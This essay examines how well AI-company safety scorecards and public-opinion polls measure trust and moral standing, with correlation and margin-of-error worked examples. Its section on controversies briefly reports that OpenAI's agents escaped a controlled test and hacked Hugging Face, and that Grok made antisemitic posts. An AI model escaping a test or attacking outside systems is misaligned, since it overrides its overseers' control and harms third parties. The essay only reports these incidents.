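*Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani's paper on the AI Pluralism Index (AIPI), defines pluralism as the degree to which people affected by AI can shape how developers build and use it. The index is unrelated to the AI Policy Institute, which commissions polls and has the same acronym. Mushkani credits companies only for practices backed by public evidence. A company gets no credit for an advisory board, for example, unless it has published the board's charter, members, meeting schedule and output. Press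 releases and statements of principle don't count, nor do documents behind a login or private assurances to the researchers.

Other scorecards could usefully copy how Mushkani handles missing evidence. He calculates three scores for each company. The evidence score counts every unknown practice as zero, the known-only score ignores unknown practices, and the optimistic score gives them full marks. He also reports the coverage, which is the share of indicators for which he found evidence. Within a group of equally weighted indicators, the scores are related as follows:

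evidence score = coverage × known-only score

optimistic score = evidence score + (1 − coverage)

In Mushkani's pilot, OpenAI had a known-only score of 0.32 with coverage of about 40%, and Anthropic had 0.20 with about 28%. If coverage was the same in all four parts of the index, OpenAI's score could be anywhere between 0.13 and 0.73, and Anthropic's anywhere between 0.06 and 0.78. The ranges overlap almost completely because Mushkani had no evidence on most of the indicators for either company. More evidence could therefore eliminate or reverse OpenAI's lead.

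SaferAI gives 0% to any practice that a framework doesn't mention, as in Mushkani's evidence score. The result is a fair measure of what a company has promised, but headlines about companies' "risk management" encourage readers to take it as a measure of what the company does, which is unfair to the company.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Scorecards that credit written commitments can overrate a company that breaks them. xAI had committed to sharing its test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card. Grok 4's results on hacking tests also exceeded the danger thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published the following month. SaferAI scores xAI on the wording of that final version, so the missing model card didn't lower the score.

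Companies may also find it easier to make commitments they are unlikely to have to act on. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers. This may be because the smaller companies have better ideas, or because a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise to halt development at a certain threshold without expecting to reach it. Nobody can tell whether the company would keep that promise until one of its models reaches the threshold.

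At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish these frameworks. By SaferAI's count, 12 companies kept the promise and six did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Those six had only to publish a document, and anyone could check whether they had. Keeping the commitments inside a framework is harder. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), which independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes implementation of the 12 frameworks as mixed.

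In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing and security. In the most direct test of conduct, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on whether their publicly disclosed behaviour fulfilled these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

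Wang and colleagues measured companies' conduct more directly than SaferAI did, but they could score only what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent security has good reason not to publicize the details, so a zero for protecting model weights could mean either that the company broke its promise or that it didn't disclose what it had done. When a company has promised to publish something, finding nothing is much stronger evidence of a broken promise, because a report that outsiders can't find hasn't been published.

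A study that scores companies from their documents would be more informative if it separated broken promises from those that nobody could check. Suppose a company makes ten promises, and researchers find that it has kept four, broken one and left no evidence about the other five. If they count missing evidence as failure, the company scores 40%. If they leave those five promises out, it scores 80%. Secrecy would lower a company's score under the first method and could raise it under the second, so readers need to see all three counts.

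Independent auditors could settle many of the unknown cases, but few frameworks provide for audits. G42 promises an external audit every year. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but they would check only whether staff had followed the procedures, not whether the procedures worked. None of the 12 companies commits to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

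California's SB-53 makes companies liable for breaking commitments in their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This encourages companies to keep their commitments, but also to make fewer of them. If a company changed "will" to "may" throughout its framework, its SaferAI score and legal risk would both fall, even if it tested its models exactly as before.

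## Testing whether the measures capture moral standing

A poll or scorecard is valid if it measures what its makers claim. Researchers can't check its results against the right answers, because nobody has a correct list of which AI companies deserve trust or have moral standing, but they can check whether the results follow the patterns expected of a valid measure. Two scorecards that both measure care with dangerous models should rank companies similarly. If the public recognises careful companies, polls should produce a similar ranking. People who say they trust AI companies should also be more willing than others to accept those companies' word on safety.

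### Whether scorecards agree

On 17 July 2025 the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both published ratings of AI companies, and five companies appear in both. The Institute's AI Safety Index averages an expert panel's letter grades for six areas of practice, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, while SaferAI scored only the companies' safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch (2025), Stein-Perlman's website, has another ranking from four days earlier.

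| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1st) | 35% (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4th) | 18% (5th) | 3% (5th) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5th) | 22% (3rd) | 5% (4th) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is:

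rank correlation = 1 − (6 × S) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same ranks in the index and in SaferAI's ratings. Google DeepMind and xAI each differ by one place and Meta by two, so S is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The correlation is 1 − 36 ÷ 120, or 0.70. By the same method, AI Lab Watch's ranking has a correlation of 0.80 with the index and 0.70 with SaferAI's ratings.

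Five companies are too few for these figures to prove much. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, 14 would match the index at least as well as SaferAI's order does, so a random order would do as well about 12% of the time. The correlation would have to be at least 0.90 to pass the usual 5% standard.

Small changes in the scores can also change the rank correlation substantially. If SaferAI had placed Google DeepMind just above Meta, which was only two points ahead, the correlation would have been 0.90. If it had placed OpenAI just above Anthropic, also a two-point gap, the correlation would have been 0.60. The ordinary correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks and so gives large gaps more weight, is 0.86.

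Adding more companies would help only if they were hard to rank. DeepSeek ranked below all five companies in both the index and AI Lab Watch, so including it raises the correlation between the two from 0.80 to 0.89 but doesn't help settle the order of the companies in dispute. SaferAI's ratings are harder to extend because none of the four companies in the 2026 index besides these five had published a full safety framework for SaferAI to score.

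Scorecards can also agree because they share evidence. The Future of Life Institute gave its panel SaferAI's assessment as the evidence on safety frameworks, and used AI Lab Watch's tracker of safety research in its "existential safety" area. On frameworks alone, the panel's grades have a rank correlation of 0.89 with SaferAI's overall scores, if tied companies get their average rank. That is higher than the 0.70 for the whole index, as one would expect when one group grades another's evidence. But leaving out both areas doesn't change the order of the five companies in the index, so the shared evidence did not produce the 0.70.

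All three scorecards also rely heavily on what companies publish, and this shared evidence is harder to remove. A company that publishes a lot may therefore do well on all of them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

xAI shows how much this can matter. The panel gave it 2.3 for information sharing, against Meta's 1.0, partly because xAI had published the standing instructions that steer its models and had returned the Institute's questionnaire. On testing for dangerous capabilities and other risk assessment, xAI scored zero. If information sharing is left out, Meta overtakes xAI and the index's correlation with SaferAI rises to 0.90. Stein-Perlman also found xAI much better at sharing information about risks (28%) than at anything else, but that category had a weight of only 8%. xAI's fourth place in the 2025 index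 was therefore a reward for openness more than for care.

In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Meta rose to fourth place and xAI dropped to seventh of nine. Among the same five companies, the new order correlates at 0.90 with both SaferAI's 2025 ratings and Stein-Perlman's. All three now put Anthropic first and xAI last of the five, which is some evidence that they measure something in common. That may still be a mixture of careful practice and willingness to write about it.

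### A comparison with sustainability ratings

Investors have had the same problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which score companies on matters such as pollution and the treatment of workers. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six prominent agencies' ratings and found that correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. The AI scorecards seem to agree more closely, but they cover far fewer companies than the hundreds in that study. Adding a few more AI companies could easily bring the scorecards' agreement closer to that of the ESG ratings.

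Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the disagreement between agencies to measurement, where agencies assess the same attribute differently, and 38% to scope, where they assess different attributes. They attributed the remaining 6% to differences in how agencies weight the attributes.

AI scorecards have all three kinds of disagreement. Scope is the most obvious, since SaferAI's 2025 ratings cover promises in a company's framework, while the AI Safety Index also covers tests, lobbying and the treatment of whistleblowers. A company can therefore do well on one and badly on the other without an error in either.

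Disagreement over measurement is more worrying because it can occur when graders read the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) gives Meta's framework the highest mark for identifying risks, 33%, ahead of Anthropic's 28%. Yet when the panel listed each framework's strengths, it named the approach to identifying risks for Anthropic and threat modelling for Meta. These skills are closely related, so the disagreement may be partly about labels, but readers who wanted to know which company was better at finding risks would still get different answers.

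Weights seem to matter less here too. If AI Lab Watch weighted every category equally, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would stay in the same order, and Meta and xAI would tie. A reader who disagrees with a scorecard would therefore do better to check what it covers and how the graders assigned the marks before arguing about the weights.

Berg and colleagues found what they call a rater effect, in which an agency's overall opinion of a firm influences the marks it gives that firm in particular categories. The same could happen on an expert panel. A reviewer who admires Anthropic's research may read its governance documents more generously, and one who distrusts Mark Zuckerberg may read Meta's less generously. A company's grades would then look consistent across areas because of the reviewer's overall opinion. This effect might help to measure a company's moral standing among experts,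 but it would make the grades a worse guide to whether the company deserves that standing.

### Whether the public ranks companies the same way

The scorecards can't yet be compared properly with public opinion because the polls on named companies contain too little detail. Co/efficient's May 2026 survey is close in date to the 2026 index, but its published results don't give separate scores for Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI.

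Google ranked first among the five when co/efficient asked voters who would develop AI responsibly. Assuming the public ranks Google first, the correlation would be 0.70 if voters placed the other four in the same order as the index, and −0.70 if they placed them in the opposite order. The published results are consistent with either value, or anything in between.

Ratings of executives give a complete order for three companies, but the order depends on the poll. In co/efficient's survey, Dario Amodei was the least unpopular, followed by Sam Altman and then Zuckerberg. Their companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, rank in the same order in the 2026 index, so the correlation is 1. In CNBC's survey of young adults, the order was Altman, Zuckerberg, Amodei, which gives a correlation of −0.5. With only three names, a random order would match the index one time in six. The Harris Poll also ranked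 Anthropic's reputation above OpenAI's, but a random order of two companies would match the index half the time.

Suppose that a better poll did find a clear mismatch. Several explanations would be possible:

- The public may know nothing about the conduct that the experts graded. Few voters have read a safety framework, and in March 2026 fewer than half had heard of Anthropic.
- The public may be judging something else. In June 2026, 51% of adults told Verasight that social media companies did more harm than good, compared with 37% for AI companies. Meta could lose support over Instagram that it would have kept as a pure AI developer.
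- The public may be judging something that matters and that the experts missed or valued less. A voter who objects to a company's effect on jobs hasn't misunderstood its safety record.
- The scorecard may be wrong.

A company's moral standing with the public depends on what the public believes, so a mismatch between public and expert opinion could not show that the public was wrong about it. If voters don't believe that Anthropic acts on principle, it lacks moral standing with them, whatever the experts think. The experts could show at most that Anthropic deserves more standing than it has.

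Agreement between the expert and voter measures would be weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups read some of the same news. If a newspaper revealed that a company had hidden a failed test, the company's grade and popularity might both fall. The two measures would then match, even if voters had no opinion of the company's other safety work.

The public and the experts also seem to share doubts about all the companies, which a ranking doesn't show. Anthropic came first in the 2025 index with a C+, but the Future of Life Institute reports that the panel did not think any company could be trusted, with high confidence, to prevent catastrophic risks. Voters who told co/efficient that they trusted none of its eight companies to develop AI responsibly were closer to the panel's opinion than someone who thought the top company was safe.

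A question about principle would allow a fairer comparison than one about favourability. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) describes a daily survey in which people in over 40 countries say how much they trust a brand "to do the right thing", or answer "don't know". This is closer than favourability to what Mayer and colleagues call integrity. But respondents decide for themselves what the right thing is, and for a company such as Google they may well think of privacy or prices.

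### Whether approval brings deference

If favourable opinions of AI companies amounted to moral standing, most people with such opinions should be willing to let the companies judge whether a model is safe.

In Verasight's June 2026 survey, only 15% of adults would give AI companies the final say in a dispute over safety, while 49% would give it to the government.

Of the same people, 27% thought that AI companies did more good than harm, while 15% would give them the final say. So at least 12% of adults, more than two-fifths of those who approved of the companies on balance, would not defer to them. The true share is probably higher, since it is unlikely that everyone in the 15% also approved.

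People can also defer to AI companies without much belief in their motives. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed, only 9% said they were primarily designed to protect the public, while 43% said they were primarily designed to benefit the companies and 15% thought the two motives were equal. So at least 6% of adults, or about two-fifths of those who would defer, would give companies the final say without believing that their proposals are mainly meant to protect the public.

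The wording may explain this. The answer in favour of companies included a reason, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", while the answer in favour of the government did not. The companies' answer therefore appealed to people who respect their expertise, but did not suit someone who thinks a company is principled and no better informed than the government. Verasight's 15% measures deference to technical competence at least as much as to moral standing.

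The survey also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge a particular model's safety. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) explains that the two were then in a dispute over the safety of a new model, so respondents who had followed the dispute may have been taking sides for or against the administration. Someone who chose Anthropic may have respected it, or may just have distrusted the government.

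The alternatives a survey offers matter a good deal when measuring trust in AI companies. Anthropic ran its own survey, the Anthropic Public Record, to reach people who don't use AI. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, a secondhand account, reports that 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43% for independent experts. The 15% matches Verasight's figure, although the questions differ. Anthropic had no obvious reason to make AI companies look untrustworthy, which makes the low figure more believable. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported requiring independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release, so a question that offers only companies and government leaves out an option most respondents support.

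### Who should write the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a larger survey that measured both confidence in technology companies and willingness to let them make the rules. It surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. It included a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people pairs of options and randomly vary their features to find out how much each feature affects the choice.

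Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. A proposal could aim at people's safety or at innovation, come from government authorities or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally. On average, aiming at safety instead of innovation made respondents 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Having technology firms write the rules instead of government made them 2.9 points less likely to choose it.

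The effect of having firms write the rules varied by country. A positive figure means that respondents preferred technology firms to government.

| Country | Effect on the chance of being chosen | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| China | −10.5 points | ±1.5 |
| Germany | −5.7 points | ±1.5 |
| Britain | −5.2 points | ±3.0 |
| United States | −2.8 points | ±1.5 |
| India | −1.6 points | ±3.1 |
| Brazil | +2.6 points | ±1.8 |
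| South Africa | +3.0 points | ±3.5 |

Confidence in technology companies was generally higher than in government, especially in India and South Africa. Yet respondents leaned slightly towards deferring to government overall and had no clear preference in either of those two countries. If people deferred to whichever institution they had more confidence in, respondents would have clearly preferred companies.

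Lundgren and Tallberg also compared respondents by their confidence in technology companies. The more confident half had a weaker preference for government authority, but still preferred it slightly. So trust and deference to companies seem to go together. The researchers had not planned this comparison and made several others like it, so it deserves less weight than the main results.

Neither of two models supports the idea that trust in technology companies makes people want less regulation. The first used a seven-point scale of agreement that AI requires regulation. After adjustment for age, education, country and other differences, people with high trust scored 0.13 points higher than those with low trust, but the standard error was 0.08, so the true difference could easily be zero. The second model only separated people who agreed from those who didn't. It gave the high-trust group about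 30% higher odds of agreeing, and this result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The result is weaker evidence about deference than it looks, because the question didn't specify who would regulate. Someone could trust technology firms, agree that AI requires regulation, and want the firms to write the rules. In this study, self-regulation counted as regulation. The choice between government and firms is therefore the better test of deference.

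Respondents in the experiment objected to firms much less strongly than those in Verasight's survey, where Americans preferred the government by 34 points. Part of the difference must come from the method, since people choosing between whole proposals also weigh other features. But the experiment also told respondents what each proposal was for, so they didn't have to wonder whether a firm that promised safety was really protecting its profits, as 43% of Verasight's respondents suspected. By the study's estimates, people would be about 10 points more likely to choose safety rules written by firms than innovation rules written by government. Much of the public's reluctance to defer to companies may therefore be doubt about their motives, a doubt that a company with real moral standing would have overcome.

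That explanation needs some caution, because the preference for government changed with the order of the comparisons. It was 4.0 points stronger in the second group of comparisons that a respondent saw than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. Since the preference averaged 2.9 points overall, these differences imply that it was only about half a point in the first group, before earlier choices could affect the answers. The preference for safety did not change reliably with the order. People may have firm opinions about what AI rules should achieve, but hardly any about who should write them until they have to think about it in a survey.

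The results also depend on who answers. Professionals and managers with high education and income favoured government over firms by 8.6 points more than people with none of those characteristics. Respondents who correctly answered three factual questions about AI also favoured government more strongly. This is the opposite of what one would expect if greater knowledge led people to recognise companies' principles and then defer to them. But better-off people may just have more faith in government.

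### Whether confidence is a fair proxy

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in international institutions for longer. The United Nations can do little to force anyone to obey, so it matters whether people think it has a right to make decisions. In *The Elite-Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy*, Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and colleagues (2022) measured this by asking the public and leaders in politics and society in five countries how much confidence they had in six organisations, including the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization. Leaders had more confidence than the public in all six organisations, and were more confident than the public in four of the five countries.

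There is a reasonable case for measuring legitimacy by asking about confidence. Most people have never considered whether the World Bank has a right to exercise authority, but they can say how much confidence they have in it. The question works for many institutions, languages and kinds of respondent, so answers can be compared. It is also about the institution in general, so it should pick up attitudes that outlast reactions to a single decision.

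The main objection is that people may express confidence in an institution because they like what it is currently doing. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2003) tested this in *Measuring Attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court*, using a national survey. They compared answers about confidence with answers to several questions about loyalty to the Court, such as whether it might be better to do away with the Court if it started making many decisions that most people disagreed with. Confidence reflected both loyalty to the Court and satisfaction with its current performance, but it reflected satisfaction more strongly. They recommended asking several questions about loyalty instead of asking about confidence.

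Confidence also includes a general mood about institutions. In the study by Lundgren and Tallberg, confidence in technology companies had a correlation of 0.44 with confidence in the respondent's own government. Squaring that figure shows that the two share about 19% of their variation, even though governments and technology companies have little in common. Some of the other 81% must be random error, but some could reflect opinions about technology companies in particular.

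Verasight's results by age show why loyalty and satisfaction need separate questions. Adults under 30 were the most likely of any age group both to say that President Trump's policies had made their personal finances worse (72%) and to want the government to have the final say on AI safety (58%). Many of them evidently accept the government's right to decide but dislike what its present leaders have done. A poll that measured only confidence in the government might have missed that.

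Confidence is probably a worse proxy for moral standing when the institution is a company than when it is a court or international body. The Supreme Court's job is to decide cases, so confidence in it is at least confidence about decisions. A technology company mainly sells products, and a customer can have great confidence in its phones without having thought about whether it should decide anything for other people. The measure is still useful for comparing groups or following one company over time, if the question wording stays the same. But it doesn't measure whether people would accept the company's judgement when they had reason to dislike it, which is when moral standing would make a difference.

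### Questions that would separate principle, competence and deference

A pollster could measure moral standing more accurately by asking separate questions about a company's principles, its competence, and whether respondents would defer to it. Each question below names one company and describes a specific situation.

| What it measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Principle | Suppose that keeping one of its published safety rules would cost the company a year's profit. How likely is it to keep the rule? |
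| Competence | Suppose that the company honestly tries to find out whether a new model is dangerous. How likely is it to get the right answer? |
| Deference | The company announces that a new model is safe. Should the government accept this, or require an independent test before release? |
| Reason for deferring (only for those who would accept) | What is your main reason? |

The question about principle specifies that keeping the rule would hurt the company, because it is easy to believe that a company will keep a rule when doing so is harmless. The question about competence assumes honest effort, so that people who doubt the company's motives can still recognize its engineers' skill. The question about deference offers an independent test because many people distrust both companies and government. The last question should be open-ended. "It has kept its word before" would indicate moral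 standing, "they know more than anyone else" would indicate respect for expertise, and "the tests would just waste time" would indicate neither.

Even with good wording, a favourable opinion of a company could influence all the answers. A conjoint experiment would deal with this better. The pollster could describe invented companies and randomly vary whether each had given up a large contract to keep a safety rule and whether outside testers had found serious mistakes in its last safety report. Respondents would then say whether the government should accept each company's word that a model was safe.

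If people were more willing to accept a company's word because it gave up the contract, whatever its testing record, they would be deferring to its reputation for principle. If only the testing record mattered, they would be deferring to its competence. The pollster could also put the questions to legislators and regulators, whose deference has more practical effect, and then check whether they actually waive tests for the companies they call principled.

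## Measuring change after a controversy

In a September 2026 poll by Reuters and the research firm Ipsos, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March, according to the Reuters report *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, published in The Straits Times. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. The timing alone does not show that the break-in turned people against AI.

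A change in trust can be attributed to a controversy only if pollsters asked the same question before and after it, and the change is larger than chance would often produce. Opinion of comparable companies or industries should have changed less, and no other news from the same weeks should explain the change equally well.

The same poll found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. This question is closer to safety stewardship than one about AI's impact on society, but without a result for the same question from before the break-in, nobody can tell whether the break-in raised that percentage.

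### Whether the change is larger than chance

The standard error of a poll result is the typical size of its sampling error. When a pollster compares two separate samples, both errors affect the comparison:

standard error of the change = √( d₁ × p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + d₂ × p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂ )

As before, p is the share giving the answer, n is the number of respondents and d is the design effect. Each poll has its own values. The margin of error for the change is 1.96 times the result.

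In September, p was 0.39 and n was 1,277. It is unclear which August poll produced the 36%. Ipsos (2026) polled about 4,500 adults from 29 July to 3 August, but its regular political polls are smaller, such as the June poll of 1,262 adults (Ipsos, 2026). The June poll's published margin of 2.8 points matches the formula's result with a design effect of about 1. The table uses that value for both polls, which makes the three-point rise as likely as possible to pass the test.

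| August sample | Standard error of the change | Margin of error for the change | Chance of a gap this large if opinion had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,262 | 1.9 points | 3.8 points | 12% |
| 4,505 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points | Just over 5% |

The rise is clearly not statistically significant at the 5% level with the smaller August sample, and it narrowly misses significance with the larger one. But Reuters rounds its percentages, so the unrounded gap between the two results could be anywhere from two to four points, and a gap of nearly four would be significant with either sample. The two polls are therefore consistent with either a small rise in hostility to AI or no rise.

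"The highest share since March" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the pollsters asked the question monthly, September's poll was the seventh. Even if opinion hadn't changed, the latest of seven polls would have been the highest by chance about one time in seven.

Most polls about AI companies survey between 1,000 and 2,000 people, which is too few to detect modest changes. The next table gives the margin of error for a change between two polls of equal size when about half the respondents give the answer in question.

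| People in each poll | Design effect of 1 | Design effect of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.2 points | 7.8 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |

A real change has to be about 1.4 times these figures before a pollster has an 80% chance of detecting it. With 1,000 people in each poll and a design effect of 1.6, that is eight points. If a scandal lowered trust in a company by five points, two such polls would miss the fall more often than not. So a newspaper report of "no significant change" after a scandal does not show that the scandal did no damage.

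Pollsters can get a more precise result from the same number of interviews by questioning the same people twice. A suspicious person tends to be suspicious both times, so much of the sampling error cancels out. If both polls have the same margin of error, and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, then:

margin of error for the change = margin of one poll × √( 2 × (1 − r) )

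The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026 had a margin of error of 3.48 percentage points. For a change between two separate samples like it, the margin would be 4.9 points. Interviewing the same people both times would reduce that to 3.1 points if the correlation between their first and second answers (r) were 0.6. Separate samples would have to be two and a half times as large to match that. However, a first interview about AI may lead people to pay more attention to news about it, so that they are no longer typical of the public.

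### What else happened in the same weeks

The August poll is a poor baseline for the break-in because it probably came afterwards too. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to its technical report on the incident (August 2026). Many August respondents could already have read about the break-in. They would not have read the detailed reports that OpenAI and two outside research groups published on 26 August, so the three-point rise might reflect the later coverage. The polls taken between March and early July are a better baseline for measuring the effect of the break-in itself on the September results.

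Other news could also explain the change. Earlier in September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Data centres were annoying people who lived nearby and had become an issue in the November elections. 69% of respondents also said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight.

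The companies' calls for a slowdown make the 73% especially hard to interpret. Someone who had just heard the head of an AI company ask for stronger oversight might believe him and therefore tell a pollster that the companies weren't doing enough. Her answer would be closer to trust in the company than distrust.

A comparison can remove some of this background. Suppose reporters discover that Merrowby, the invented company from earlier, hid a failed safety test. Trust in Merrowby falls from 45% to 36%. Over the same weeks, trust in a rival AI company falls from 41% to 37%, and trust in phone manufacturers falls from 50% to 49%. The scandal's estimated effect is Merrowby's nine-point fall minus the fall in the comparison, which is eight points using phone manufacturers and five using the rival.

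Which estimate is better depends on why trust in the rival fell. If people concluded that all AI companies hide failed tests, the scandal caused some of the rival's loss too, and the five-point estimate is too low. If the rival lost support because of an unrelated story about AI and jobs, five points is closer to the truth and eight is too high. A pollster should ask about both the rival and another industry, since a single comparison can't distinguish these cases. She should also use several earlier readings to check whether trust in Merrowby was already falling faster than trust in the others.

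The pollster also needs to ask about the conduct at issue. Answers about whether Merrowby publishes its test results honestly should change more after the scandal than answers about whether people like Merrowby. If both fall by the same amount, respondents are probably expressing a general dislike of the company, and the honesty question adds little information.

### Six controversies and the instruments around them

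Few surveys or scorecards collected data at the right times to measure the effects of the main controversies of 2023 to 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans twice about their confidence in AI companies, in August 2024 and February 2026. Reuters and Ipsos ran an early poll on AI in August 2025, described in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its scorecard: *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) in December 2024, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) in July 2025, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) in December 2025 and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) in July 2026.

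| Date | What happened | Nearest measure before | Nearest measure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–22 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. | AI Policy Institute poll, July 2023 | Pew Research Center, August 2024 |
| May 2024 | The two leaders of OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks left, and reporters revealed that departing staff had to promise not to disparage the company or risk losing their shares. | AI Policy Institute poll, July 2023 | Pew Research Center, August 2024 |
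| August–September 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. | Pew Research Center, August 2024 | SaferAI's ratings, October 2024 |
| March–July 2025 | Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, while OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and xAI released Grok 4 without one. | Future of Life Institute, December 2024 | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 (too early for Grok 4) |
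| July 2025 | xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on the social network X. | Future of Life Institute, evidence to 24 June 2025 | Ipsos, 13–18 August 2025 |
| October 2024 onwards | Bereaved families sued Character.AI and Google, and from August 2025 OpenAI, alleging that chatbots had encouraged suicides. | For the first OpenAI suit: Ipsos, August 2025 | Future of Life Institute, evidence to 8 November 2025 |

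None of these pairs is a proper before-and-after measurement. The AI Policy Institute and Pew asked different questions, and Pew has no baseline of its own for the board crisis or the safety team departures because it first asked its question after both.

The Future of Life Institute published the second edition of its AI Safety Index on 17 July 2025, about a week after Grok's antisemitic posts, and gave Grok's developer, xAI, a D. The Institute had stopped collecting evidence in June, and its reviewers finished scoring in early July, so the D was not a verdict on the posts, though a reader could easily have taken it as one. Interpreting a scorecard therefore requires knowing when evidence collection ended, which can be weeks before publication.

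### Pew's flat total

The best repeated measure of trust in AI companies is Pew's, because both surveys used the same question and answer options. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in August 2024. The share choosing each answer changed by no more than two points, but Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions.

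| Little or no confidence | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| **US government to regulate AI effectively** | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 70% | 61% | −9 |
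| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 54% | 74% | +20 |

Pew surveyed more than 5,000 people each time. If the design effect was the same in both surveys, the margin of error for a change is about 2.2 points among all respondents and a little over three points within each party, which made up roughly half the sample. Either party's shift on companies is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

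Politics is the most likely explanation. Donald Trump returned to the presidency between the two surveys, which would explain why Democrats lost confidence in the government and Republicans gained it. Each party's opinion of the companies moved in the same direction as its opinion of the government, but by less. People may have come to see the technology companies as allies of the administration, or may have let their opinion of one powerful institution affect their opinion of another. A scandal over missing safety reports would probably have lowered confidence in the companies somewhat among both Democrats and Republicans.

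The controversies may still have had an effect. If they had lowered confidence by three points in each party, and politics had raised Republicans' confidence by ten points and lowered Democrats' by another three, Pew would have recorded the figures in the table. Two surveys 18 months apart can't separate these influences. To measure the effect of Grok's posts, a pollster would have needed to ask Pew's question in both June and August 2025.

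Confidence in the companies did not rise as more Americans used their products, either. The share using chatbots rose from 33% to 49% over the same period, though Pew changed the question's wording slightly.

### Other series

Bentley University and the polling firm Gallup have asked Americans about AI every year since 2023. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Trust had risen gradually over the previous two years and was still somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2023 or 2024.

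OpenAI's board crisis, the departures from its safety team and the fight over SB 1047 all happened while trust was improving, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that controversies drive trust. Perhaps few people noticed them. The question also covers every business that uses AI, as EY's British one does, so someone could be appalled by OpenAI's exit agreements and still answer favourably.

Gallup describes the fall from 31% to 27% as slight. With a design effect of 1.6, each year's survey would need about 1,600 respondents for a four-point drop to exceed sampling error. Among adults under 30, the fall was much larger, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The ten-point fall would exceed sampling error with about 230 young adults in each survey.

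The change among young adults seems to be broader than distrust of companies. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points in the last year. A recent graduate who can't find work has a reason to resent businesses that use AI, however carefully they use it.

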